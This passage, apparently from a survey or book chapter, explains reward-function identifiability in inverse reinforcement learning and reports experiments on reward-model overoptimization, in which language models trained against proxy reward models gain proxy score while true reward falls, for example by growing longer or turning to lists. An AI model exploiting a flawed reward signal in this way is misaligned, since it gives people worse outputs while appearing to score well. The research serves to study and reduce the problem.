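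The theorem applies to any data that can be calculated from the expected values of a person's actions, including her behaviour under all the standard planners. So behaviour that was enough to find an optimal policy in the old environment guarantees nothing about the actions whose effects differ in a new one. Skalse and colleagues mention the common practice of training a robot in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's.

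For such slight differences, the theorem may overstate the problem. If the chance of fish rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, a reward function needs values of −199 for fish and 201 for meat to bring the menu down to −3. That function can be ruled out if we know that every dinner is worth between −10 and 10 to the woman. With those limits, the menu stays better than going home as long as the chance of fish is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Skalse and colleagues place no limits on the size of rewards, so in their theorem a small change in the dynamics is as bad as a large one.

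The result also depends on allowing rewards to vary with the resulting state. If the reward depends only on what the woman does, *a* has a single value of 1, and there are no separate values for fish and meat to adjust. But a machine with such a reward function would wrongly keep ordering for her after the fish ran out. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting rewards in this way assumes that the person doesn't care which result follows, and that this assumption may or may not be warranted. The observer can instead treat fish and meat as states with their own rewards, but then needs data about those states.

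Error-prone comparisons of short episodes provide such data, and the theorem doesn't cover them. If someone asks the woman to choose between an evening with fish and an evening with meat, reward 1 predicts that she will pick each half the time, and reward 2 predicts that she will almost always pick fish. With unlimited comparisons, an observer can work out the reward of everything that could happen in the old environment, but learns nothing about a dish that the kitchen has never served.

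### What a stronger optimizer finds

Reward 2 is 4 higher than reward 1 for fish and 4 lower for meat. The surprise menu is equally likely to bring either dish, so these differences cancel and do not affect the woman's behaviour. But an optimizer that can influence which dish arrives can change those odds. Under reward 2 the menu is worth 8*p* − 3, where *p* is the chance of fish. An optimizer that can secure fish will therefore give up as much as 8 to get it instead of meat under reward 2, but nothing under reward 1.

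If reward 1 is right, a machine working from reward 2 may waste nearly 8 on getting fish. If reward 2 is right, a machine working from reward 1 will serve meat whenever meat is slightly cheaper, and the woman loses nearly 8. Neither machine makes a mistake when its only choices are the menu and going home.

An error *e* in the attributed values could go undetected when the planner was unknown. Here it goes undetected because outcomes are averaged, and an optimizer again maximizes *R* + *e*. It will pick the option with the highest *e* among those that are equally good for the person, and it will accept a worse option if *e* is high enough to make up the difference. A stronger search is more likely to find an option where *e* is large because it covers more options, including ones that separate outcomes the person always met together.

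But greater power does not always increase regret. If the machine discovered a dish worth 20 under both reward functions, it would order that dish whichever function it used, and the disagreement about fish and meat would cause no regret.

### Watching the same person in several environments

The machine would have identified the right reward function after one evening without fish. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much an experimenter can learn by changing the environment in this way. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns the scale of the rewards, and no behaviour in any environment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the experimenter hasn't yet tried the right environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a certain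 square. A second square on the way may also be rewarding. The experimenter can discover this by moving the walls, for instance if the agent settles for the second square when it is at most four steps away and the first is at least eleven.

Their algorithm assumes an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. He first lets the agent choose one state from each pair, testing many pairs at a time, until he finds its best and worst states. For every other state, he offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. He adjusts the odds, halving the uncertainty each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. The odds give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Because he can test all the states in the same experiment, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, he needs about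 27 experiments.

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to suppose that anyone could alter a person's environment so freely. They also study an experimenter who has to pick from a fixed list of environments, and show that he does nearly as well as possible by always picking the one expected to rule out the most reward functions. How much he learns depends on which environments are on the list. They also assume that rewards depend only on states and that the agent acts optimally in every environment, which requires it to know how each one works. Even under these assumptions, no experiment can rule out a constant reward function, because every action is optimal when all states are equally rewarding, and their definition of success disregards this possibility.

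These assumptions are hard to meet for the woman who sends money to her sister abroad. To find out whether she wants cheerful letters or her sister's welfare, an experimenter would have to put her in a situation where cheerful letters don't mean her sister is well, and tell her so. He could instead ask her what she would do in such a situation, but then he would be relying on her answer rather than her behaviour. A machine that can forge letters creates the situation without asking her.

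Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need only two environments because they assume more about the planner. Their agent gains a small, known bonus for being unpredictable, so it takes every action with nonzero probability, and an observer can calculate from the probabilities how much better one action is than another. A single environment with *n* states and *k* actions has *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one unknown for each state, which is how good it is to be there, counting everything that will follow. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of these unknowns fits the behaviour.

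Values are hard to infer from behaviour because people act for both present rewards and expected future ones. A student who studies every evening may enjoy studying, or may dislike it and want the degree. If a second student with the same values cares much less about the future and studies less, that suggests they both want the degree. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount rates, or in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, determines the reward function up to an added constant. A single environment can also be enough if the task ends at a known time with a known final reward, and the agent's actions are varied enough. They note that many existing methods avoid the ambiguity by tacitly assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

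The requirement that the two environments be "sufficiently different" matters in practice because an observer must estimate the probabilities from a limited record. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in these estimates become large errors in the rewards. Cao and colleagues also attach rewards to states and actions rather than to results, so to apply their theorem to the restaurant we would have to treat fish and meat as states.

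They relate their work to the Lucas critique, an old warning in economics that a model fitted to people's past decisions may fail when the government changes its policy, because people will then decide differently. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) similarly complain that most earlier work in their field aimed to reproduce good behaviour in environments the machine had already seen. They aim instead to generalize to new tasks.

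### Impatience

A machine that knows a person's planner may still use a different one itself. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that this is risky when the two planners discount the future differently. Most work on inferring rewards assumes exponential discounting, which gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of γᵗ, where γ is a number up to 1. Many behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*) for some positive number *k*. Only exponential discounting guarantees that a person's preference between two plans never reverses merely because time has passed.

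In their example, joining a gym is worth −1 to a woman, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With *k* equal to 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 while she is still at home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of planner. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees this and never joins.

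Suppose the machine knows that she is naive and knows exactly how she discounts. The second reward function below, under which she enjoys joining and gets nothing from exercise, produces the same behaviour through the same planner.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, as she sees it at home | 1 | 1 |
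| Value of exercising, as she sees it at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | 0 |
| Value of joining and going home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

A machine that gives later rewards full weight will get her to exercise if it uses the first reward function, and let her go home if it uses the second. If the first is correct, using the second gives her 14 less reward.

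Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a given form of exponential discounting. This requires only that the person and the machine differ in how much they weight the next step relative to the present one. The theorem doesn't show how often the difference is serious, and Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three planners describes people best. A machine could avoid the problem by discounting as the woman does, but it would then have to choose between her preference at home, where she wants to exercise, and her preference at the gym, where she doesn't.

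We cannot realistically expect to know someone's planner exactly. If the machine wrongly assumes that the woman gives the future full weight, it will infer from her behaviour at the gym that exercising and its benefits are together worth −1 to her, when they are worth 14. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of a person's planner yields a mostly accurate reward function. They derive exact conditions on how far behaviour may depart from the standard models before the inferences fail. They think no model of the planner will ever be free of error, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

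### Reward functions with a small average error

The rival reward functions discussed so far fit the data exactly. A machine that learns from a limited record will more often have a reward function with a small average error, like the model of the person who seemed to enjoy boring tasks. That doesn't guarantee that its regret will be small.

Suppose a machine's reward function is exactly right about every dinner except one, which the woman meets on one evening in 10,000. That dinner is worth −100 to her, but the reward function gives it 100. The best of the other dinners is worth 9. Over her actual evenings, the average error is only 200/10,000 = 0.02. But an optimizer that can choose any dinner will serve the misjudged one every night, and its regret is 9 − (−100) = 109.

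Let *E* be the average error and *m* the share of evenings on which the rarest option occurs. The machine picks the option its reward function scores highest, so its regret is at most the error on that option plus the error on the option that is really best. Each of these occurs on at least a share *m* of evenings, so the two errors together can't exceed *E*/*m*. In the example this is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. So a low average error guarantees low regret only if it is low compared with *m*. There is no guarantee for options that never occur in the data.

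Keeping the machine close to the person's usual behaviour can limit the damage. If it may choose each dinner at most ten times as often as it occurs in the data, it can serve the terrible one on at most one evening in 1,000. The error in its estimate of any permitted policy is then at most ten times *E*, or 0.2, so it loses at most 0.4 an evening compared with the best permitted policy. But the best permitted policy may be much worse than what an unrestricted machine with the right values could achieve.

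### Predicting an agent in an unseen environment

A person who relies on a helper also has to predict what the helper will do in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an AI system's past behaviour can reveal about this. They follow Dennett in predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The observer knows the system's values but not its beliefs, and can see the utility it obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper assumes that the system maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the observed environment. Several causal models can meet these conditions but differ about what would happen in other environments.

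In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the original patients already had. Among that 40 per cent, the first treatment always worked and the second worked for half, so they add 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the first treatment's expected advantage. Nobody has seen what the treatments do for the other 60 per cent at the new blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them. Depending on what it believes, the first treatment's expected advantage could be as low as 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 or as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even though the observer's predictions have been right for every patient so far.

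If more than two-thirds of the original patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, the advantage would have been positive on every causal model. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose the first treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when such a conclusion is possible for any change that fixes some variables at known values. Whenever their condition fails, two causal models fit all the behaviour but lead to different decisions. Data from several environments narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out no decision.

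Bellot and colleagues also let the AI's beliefs about the original patients be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. The lowest possible advantage for the first treatment then falls from −0.4 to about −0.55.

The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the utility the observer sees, such as its own idea of what counts as recovery. If the AI counts as recovered at least 90 per cent of the patients who really recover, the lowest possible advantage is −0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two ideas of recovery are related, the lowest possible advantage is −1, and the AI's record with past patients gives him no reason to expect it to choose one treatment over the other.

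## Controlled experiments with learned rewards

The theorems show that two reward functions can fit the same evidence and still lead an optimizer to different actions, but they don't show how much harm this does in trained systems. Researchers have measured this with reward models, which are neural networks that score a text by how much human judges would probably like it.

### How developers train, test and use a reward model

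A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and usually assume that the judge is Boltzmann-rational. Under the resulting Bradley–Terry model, if a reward model gives the answers scores of *r*1 and *r*2, the judge should pick the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*1 − *r*2)), which is 73 per cent when the first scores 1 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then test it on comparisons they held back, and its accuracy is the share in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score.

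So far the reward model has only predicted judges. To optimize with it, developers can use best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and they keep the one with the highest score. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. For best-of-*n*, the divergence from the original model is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 when *n* is 10 and 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

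Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't fully determine the scores, however many are collected, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The addition makes no difference if the machine only chooses among answers to that prompt, but it does matter if the machine can steer people towards the prompts whose answers score highest.

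### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They first trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each copy had a different seed, which set its starting parameters and its sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models of each size for each task. In one task, where judges had compared summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models predicted 71.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

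The table shows the results of using these models to pick the best of several summaries. It compares models trained from different copies of T5. If we treat one model's scores as the true reward and let another model choose the summary, the average regret is the difference between the two columns of scores.

| Summaries to choose from | How often two models pick the same one | Average score a model gives its own pick | Average score it gives the other's pick | Regret | Regret as a share of the possible gain |
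|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1.31 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 24% |
| 4 | 62% | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 16 | 40% | 2.45 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 24% |
| 64 | 26% | 2.88 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 24% |

A summary chosen at random scores 0.67, so the possible gain with 64 summaries is 2.88 − 0.67 = 2.21. The models very often disagree about the best summary, and they disagree more often as the search widens. The regret also grows, but it stays at about a quarter of the possible gain, so choosing with the wrong model still achieves about three-quarters of that gain. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a regret of 0.53 is moderate: a judge whose preferences matched one model exactly would prefer that model's pick to the other's about 63 per cent of the time.

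The models in the first row were about equally accurate, but they didn't always make the same predictions. Given two ordinary summaries, they disagreed about which was better 22 per cent of the time. They are therefore a weaker case of predictive equivalence than the two interpretations of Ada, which never disagree about her desserts.

Reinforcement learning searches further than best-of-64, and here Eisenstein and colleagues found losses as well as missed gains. They scored the results with an evaluator, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons, which had an accuracy of 79.5 per cent. When they optimized against a single 220-million-parameter model, the evaluator's score rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as they relaxed the penalty on drift from 0.5 to 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at 0.01. With the 3-billion-parameter models, it rose throughout, from −0.74 to 1.73. But because the evaluator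 was trained on the same comparisons, it could share the smaller models' mistakes. When they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge the results, they found signs of decline even at the largest size.

They also averaged the scores of five reward models. When a single 3-billion-parameter model was used to choose among 64 summaries, the chosen summary scored higher on the yardstick than one from the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent with an average of five models trained from different copies of T5. Averaging did not help when all five shared a mistake. In a task where judges compared answers from a digital assistant, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were lists, both for the average and for three of its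 five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. If reward models all learned from the same data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right about unusual answers.

### True reward that rises and then falls

A cleaner measurement needs a true reward that the experimenter can look up for any answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

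The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and if the formula continues to hold, the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the last *d*.

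One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it selected one about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it selected one about a pothole. The gold model scored that at 0.55, which is also higher than its score for the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. An experiment like this measures how far one network departs from another. Gao and colleagues write that it leaves out another source of error, the mismatch between what judges choose and what people actually want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann on that problem.

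Later work has found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured performance by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic in *d*, like the formula for best-of-*n*, had a similar error, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

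### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar answers

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a standard set of answers. But during reinforcement learning, a reward model scores answers from the language model being trained, and these may look quite different. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied this difference in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained five new reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. Some of the comparisons were between answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and the rest were between answers from the 2.8-billion-parameter language model they were about to train.

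| Share of prompts with the language model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |

The accuracies of the last three reward models on the UltraFeedback answers differ by less than one percentage point. The last model is the most accurate of all five on those answers, but the least accurate on the answers it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues report that training with reward models like this one, which are accurate on the public data but not on the language model's own answers, tended to lower the true reward.

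The last column measures how widely each reward model's scores for the language model's answers vary, with all the reward models put on a common scale. Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning is slow when this variance is low, because the scores then barely indicate how the language model should change. To demonstrate this, they altered ArmoRM's scores so that every ranking stayed the same but the scores lay close together, with a variance of 0.11. The altered reward model is perfectly accurate, but over six passes through the prompts it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models raised it more than ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback, though these figures come from only a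 handful of reward models.

This finding is about the speed of optimization. With best-of-*n*, a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer available, whatever its variance. But developers usually stop reinforcement learning early, partly because the true reward may fall if they continue. Two reward functions that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different language models. Testing whether the option picked under one reward function has regret under another assumes that the optimizer has finished searching, which is often not true in practice.

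Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The best reward model depended on which language model they were training, and it was not always the most accurate one. But the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and although the score it gave rose the most, the true reward did not rise with it.

### Whether more data would remove the disagreement

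One might object that these results have little to do with interpretation, and that reward models may disagree because they are small, were trained on too few comparisons and started from different random seeds. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging several networks into one reward model, likewise describes the problem as especially serious when reward models are too small or have limited data.

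In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that point, more data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. They also suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Eisenstein and colleagues' results from 25 reward models, because two reward models can lose the same amount of true reward on average while choosing different answers.

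The simplest kind of random error cannot explain why the true reward falls, though. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then expected to have a true reward 1 above average, and one that scores 4 above average is expected to have a true reward 2 above. Harder optimization raises the true reward by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to reward models extending a pattern beyond the answers where it held. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

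It is also unclear how quickly more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and optimized by best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any *n*, so the results assume that optimization stops at exactly the right point. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. For the smallest reward models, that formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 99.0 per cent for growth in proportion to log *M* and 80.3 per cent for growth in proportion to the square root of *M*. Both logarithmic formulas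 imply that the peak rises slowly as comparisons are added.

The square root of log *M* rises from 2.53 to 3.55 as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the formula still applied to so many. Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simplified model in which the values of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. They have not tested the formula with human judges or with reinforcement learning. They also enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

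The objection is right that no experiment of this design could reveal indeterminacy. When a gold model defines the true reward, there is always a fact about which of two answers is better, even though the comparisons don't provide enough information to determine it. But for the person a machine is serving, a mistake caused by missing data is no better than one that occurs because no such fact exists. At the rate Aouad and colleagues found, developers won't soon have enough data to rule out the first kind.

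### Clips of equal length

Some ambiguities would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose a robot has to walk to a door, where its task ends, and a judge compares short clips of it walking. Many methods assume that the judge adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to prefer the clip with the higher total. One reward function assigns −1 to every step, and another assigns +1.

| | −1 per step | +1 per step |
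|---|---|---|
| A clip of three steps towards the door | −3 | 3 |
| A clip of three steps away from the door | −3 | 3 |
| Walking straight to the door in 4 steps | −4 | 4 |
| Wandering for 10 steps before reaching it | −10 | 10 |
| Best plan | Finish as soon as possible | Never finish |

The two clips have equal sums under either reward function, so both functions predict that the judge will pick each clip half the time. Adding any number *c* to the reward for every step adds 3*c* to each clip's sum, so the difference between them stays the same. Over a whole task, it adds *c* times the number of steps, which can change which plan is best. If the judge compared the complete walks of 4 and 10 steps, one answer would probably distinguish the two reward functions. Developers often avoid the problem by making every task the same length.

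A real judge would probably prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the door. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by the regret of each action in them. With a reward of −1 per step, a robot 4 steps from the door can achieve a total of −4 at best. If it steps away, it gets −1 and is then 5 steps from the door, so its best total falls to −6 and the step has a regret of 2. A step towards the door has no regret. With +1 per step, neither step has any regret, because the robot can still walk forever. A judge who regularly prefers the approaching robot therefore fits −1 and not +1. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the regret model are always enough to find the best policy for the environment the clips come from.

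A machine that assumes such a judge adds up rewards can make serious mistakes. It will infer from comparisons of single steps that a step towards the door is worth 2 more than a step away, but not what either is worth, so values of 2 and 0 fit the judge's preferences as well as 0 and −2. With the first pair, the robot's best plan is to pace back and forth in front of the door, collecting 2 for each step towards it. With the second, its best plan is to walk straight to the door.

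Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants compared clips from a delivery game played on a grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The regret model predicted participants' choices better than the summed-reward model did, and the reward functions it inferred from those choices tended to produce better play. Without a special correction for the missing constant, the summed-reward model performed extremely badly in games of this kind, with both human and simulated judges.

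Knox and colleagues knew which play was better because they had written the rules of the game. Their data show how people judge clips when the points are given, but not what those people value outside the game. It is also not always right to assume that people judge by regret. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, one judge may praise the result and another may criticize the decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that the instructions they are given influence which they choose.

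### When the model of a person's errors is slightly wrong

A machine that assumes the wrong kind of judge has a mistaken model of the person's planner, but the mistake doesn't always matter. In their gold-model experiments, for example, Gao and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues in their main experiment, always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, but trained the small reward models as if the judge sometimes erred. Optimizing against these reward models still raised the gold score considerably before it fell. Aouad and colleagues also tried a judge that did err in the assumed way. This changed a third of the labels, but the peak score grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

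Some mistakes about how a person chooses are harmless. The woman who orders the surprise menu in 73 per cent of weeks values it 1 unit more than going home. A machine that models her as twice as decisive as she is will infer a difference of only 0.5. If it makes this mistake about all her choices, it will halve all the values it attributes to her. This is a positive affine transformation, so the machine will still choose correctly for her.

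An impulse that the machine overlooks is more serious. Suppose one option is better for a person by *D*, but an impulse worth *b* pulls her towards the other. A machine that doesn't know about the impulse infers a difference of *D* − *b*. It still picks the right option if *b* is smaller than *D*. If *b* is larger, as with Ada under interpretation A, it picks the wrong one, with a regret of *D*. Since this regret is less than *b*, a small impulse can cause only a small regret when the machine chooses between the same two options. This limit doesn't hold when the machine has to infer values from indirect evidence, because small errors can then grow, as when it works out the worth of fish and meat from orders for a surprise menu.

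In experiments, wrong assumptions about a person have led to serious errors in some cases but not in others. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models of human behaviour from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied machines with wrong information about which options a person had, and found that the results are sometimes catastrophic. For example, if a restaurant has run out of fish but the machine still counts fish as an option, it may infer from a woman's order that she prefers meat. Shah and colleagues (2019) had a machine learn a model of human behaviour from data instead of assuming one, in a separate step from learning the reward function. They concluded that this approach faces significant practical difficulties.

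## Evidence from savings plans, recommendation systems and chatbots

Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k), a retirement savings plan that takes a chosen share of each employee's pay. The employer has to preset a rate for employees who never choose one, such as zero, 3 per cent or 6 per cent of pay. Many employees keep the preset rate, whatever it is, although they are free to change it. Much like the machine that lays Ada's table, the employer arranges the options and leaves the choice to someone else. Economists have worked out the best preset rate under several accounts of why people keep it, so we can compare rival interpretations of real people by the policies that follow from them.

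### Why employees keep the preset rate

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, list four possible reasons employees keep the preset contribution rate. Changing it may take real time and effort. Employees may intend to change it but keep putting it off, or they may never think about it. Or the preset rate may act as an anchor, making nearby rates seem sensible.

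Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, express most of these explanations in one model. Let *u*(*x*) be the value to an employee of contributing at rate *x*, let *x*\* be the best rate for her, and let *d* be the preset rate. She changes the rate if

*u*(*x*\*) − *u*(*d*) > γ.

Here γ is an "as-if" cost, meaning that she behaves as if changing the rate cost her γ. If she does change it, she ends up with *u*(*x*\*) − πγ, where π (a number here, not a policy) is the share of the cost that is real. If she avoids the paperwork because it really is that tiresome, π is 1. If she overestimates how tiresome it is, π is between 0 and 1. If changing the rate never occurs to her, π is 0.

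The condition for changing the rate does not include π, so every value of π predicts the same behaviour under every preset rate. This equivalence is as exact as the one between Ada's two interpretations. Economists can estimate *u* and γ from employees' behaviour, but Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine a convincing test that would measure π, which may also vary between employees. Anchoring does not fit the model, because an anchor changes how much an employee values each rate, but Goldin and Reck extend their main results to it separately.

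Suppose a firm has 100 employees and offers two contribution rates, 3 and 6 per cent. Eighty employees are best off at 6 per cent and would lose $1,500 at 3 per cent. The other twenty are best off at 3 per cent and would lose $800 at 6 per cent. All of them behave as if changing the rate cost $2,000, so they keep whatever default the firm sets. If the firm instead had no default and made everyone choose, each employee would pick her best rate and bear whatever part of the $2,000 is real. The table shows the average employee's loss, compared with getting her best rate at no cost.

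| Share of the as-if cost that is real | Preset of 6% | Preset of 3% | No preset, everyone chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $160 | $1,200 | $0 |
| 5% | $160 | $1,200 | $100 |
| 8% | $160 | $1,200 | $160 |
| 25% | $160 | $1,200 | $500 |
| 100% | $160 | $1,200 | $2,000 |

The firm should make everyone choose if less than 8 per cent of the cost is real, and preset 6 per cent if more than 8 per cent is real. When the cost is entirely real, making everyone choose is the worst of the three policies.

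These invented numbers reproduce a threshold that Goldin and Reck estimated from 401(k) contributions at a real firm. They assumed that employees who make a choice choose well, and found that the best policy changed when the real part of the cost was 8 per cent of the whole, or about $160 for the median employee. Below that threshold, the firm should get its employees to choose, either by removing the preset or by presetting a rate so unattractive that people change it. Above it, the firm should preset the rate that the fewest employees would change, which at this firm was the rate that earned the largest matching contribution from the employer.

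The real cost could plausibly be above or below the threshold. An employee who values her time at $40 an hour would reach $160 after four hours of reading about the plan, and many people would need less time. Goldin and Reck mention two studies in which the as-if cost of switching fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once the researchers accounted for inattention. But these results don't determine π. Even if we knew that employees keep the preset rate because they don't want to think about pensions, we would still have to decide whether thinking about pensions makes them worse off, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

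### Where the rival models agree

In every row of the table, a preset of 6 per cent is better than one of 3 per cent, so an employer who had ruled out making everyone choose would not need to know π to choose between them. Similarly, according to Goldin and Reck, Bernheim and colleagues fitted several models to employees' contributions, calculated the best preset rate under each, and found that it was quite stable across models for the firms in their data. Their recommendation was close to the rule of thumb Thaler and Sunstein proposed in 2003, which is to preset the rate that the fewest people will change.

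This agreement is evidence against the idea that equally good interpretations generally lead to different plans. The agreement is partial, since Bernheim and colleagues write that their results are "theory-specific" and that the best preset rate and the amount at stake depend on the model. But they also found what they call reasonably robust justifications for particular presets, which an employer could use without knowing why its employees don't change the preset rate.

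Goldin and Reck explain that if the employer can only choose between presets, and employees' preferences over rates are reasonably well behaved, π tends not to affect which preset is best, so the interpretations usually agree. When the employer can also make employees choose a rate themselves, the interpretations recommend opposite policies, even though the employees and the evidence are the same.

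Bernheim and colleagues considered a penalty for keeping the preset rate, which would also push people to choose. Goldin and Reck report that Bernheim and colleagues warned such a penalty could do a lot of harm if some employees keep the preset whatever it costs them. Goldin and Reck reply that this is not an objection to removing the preset.

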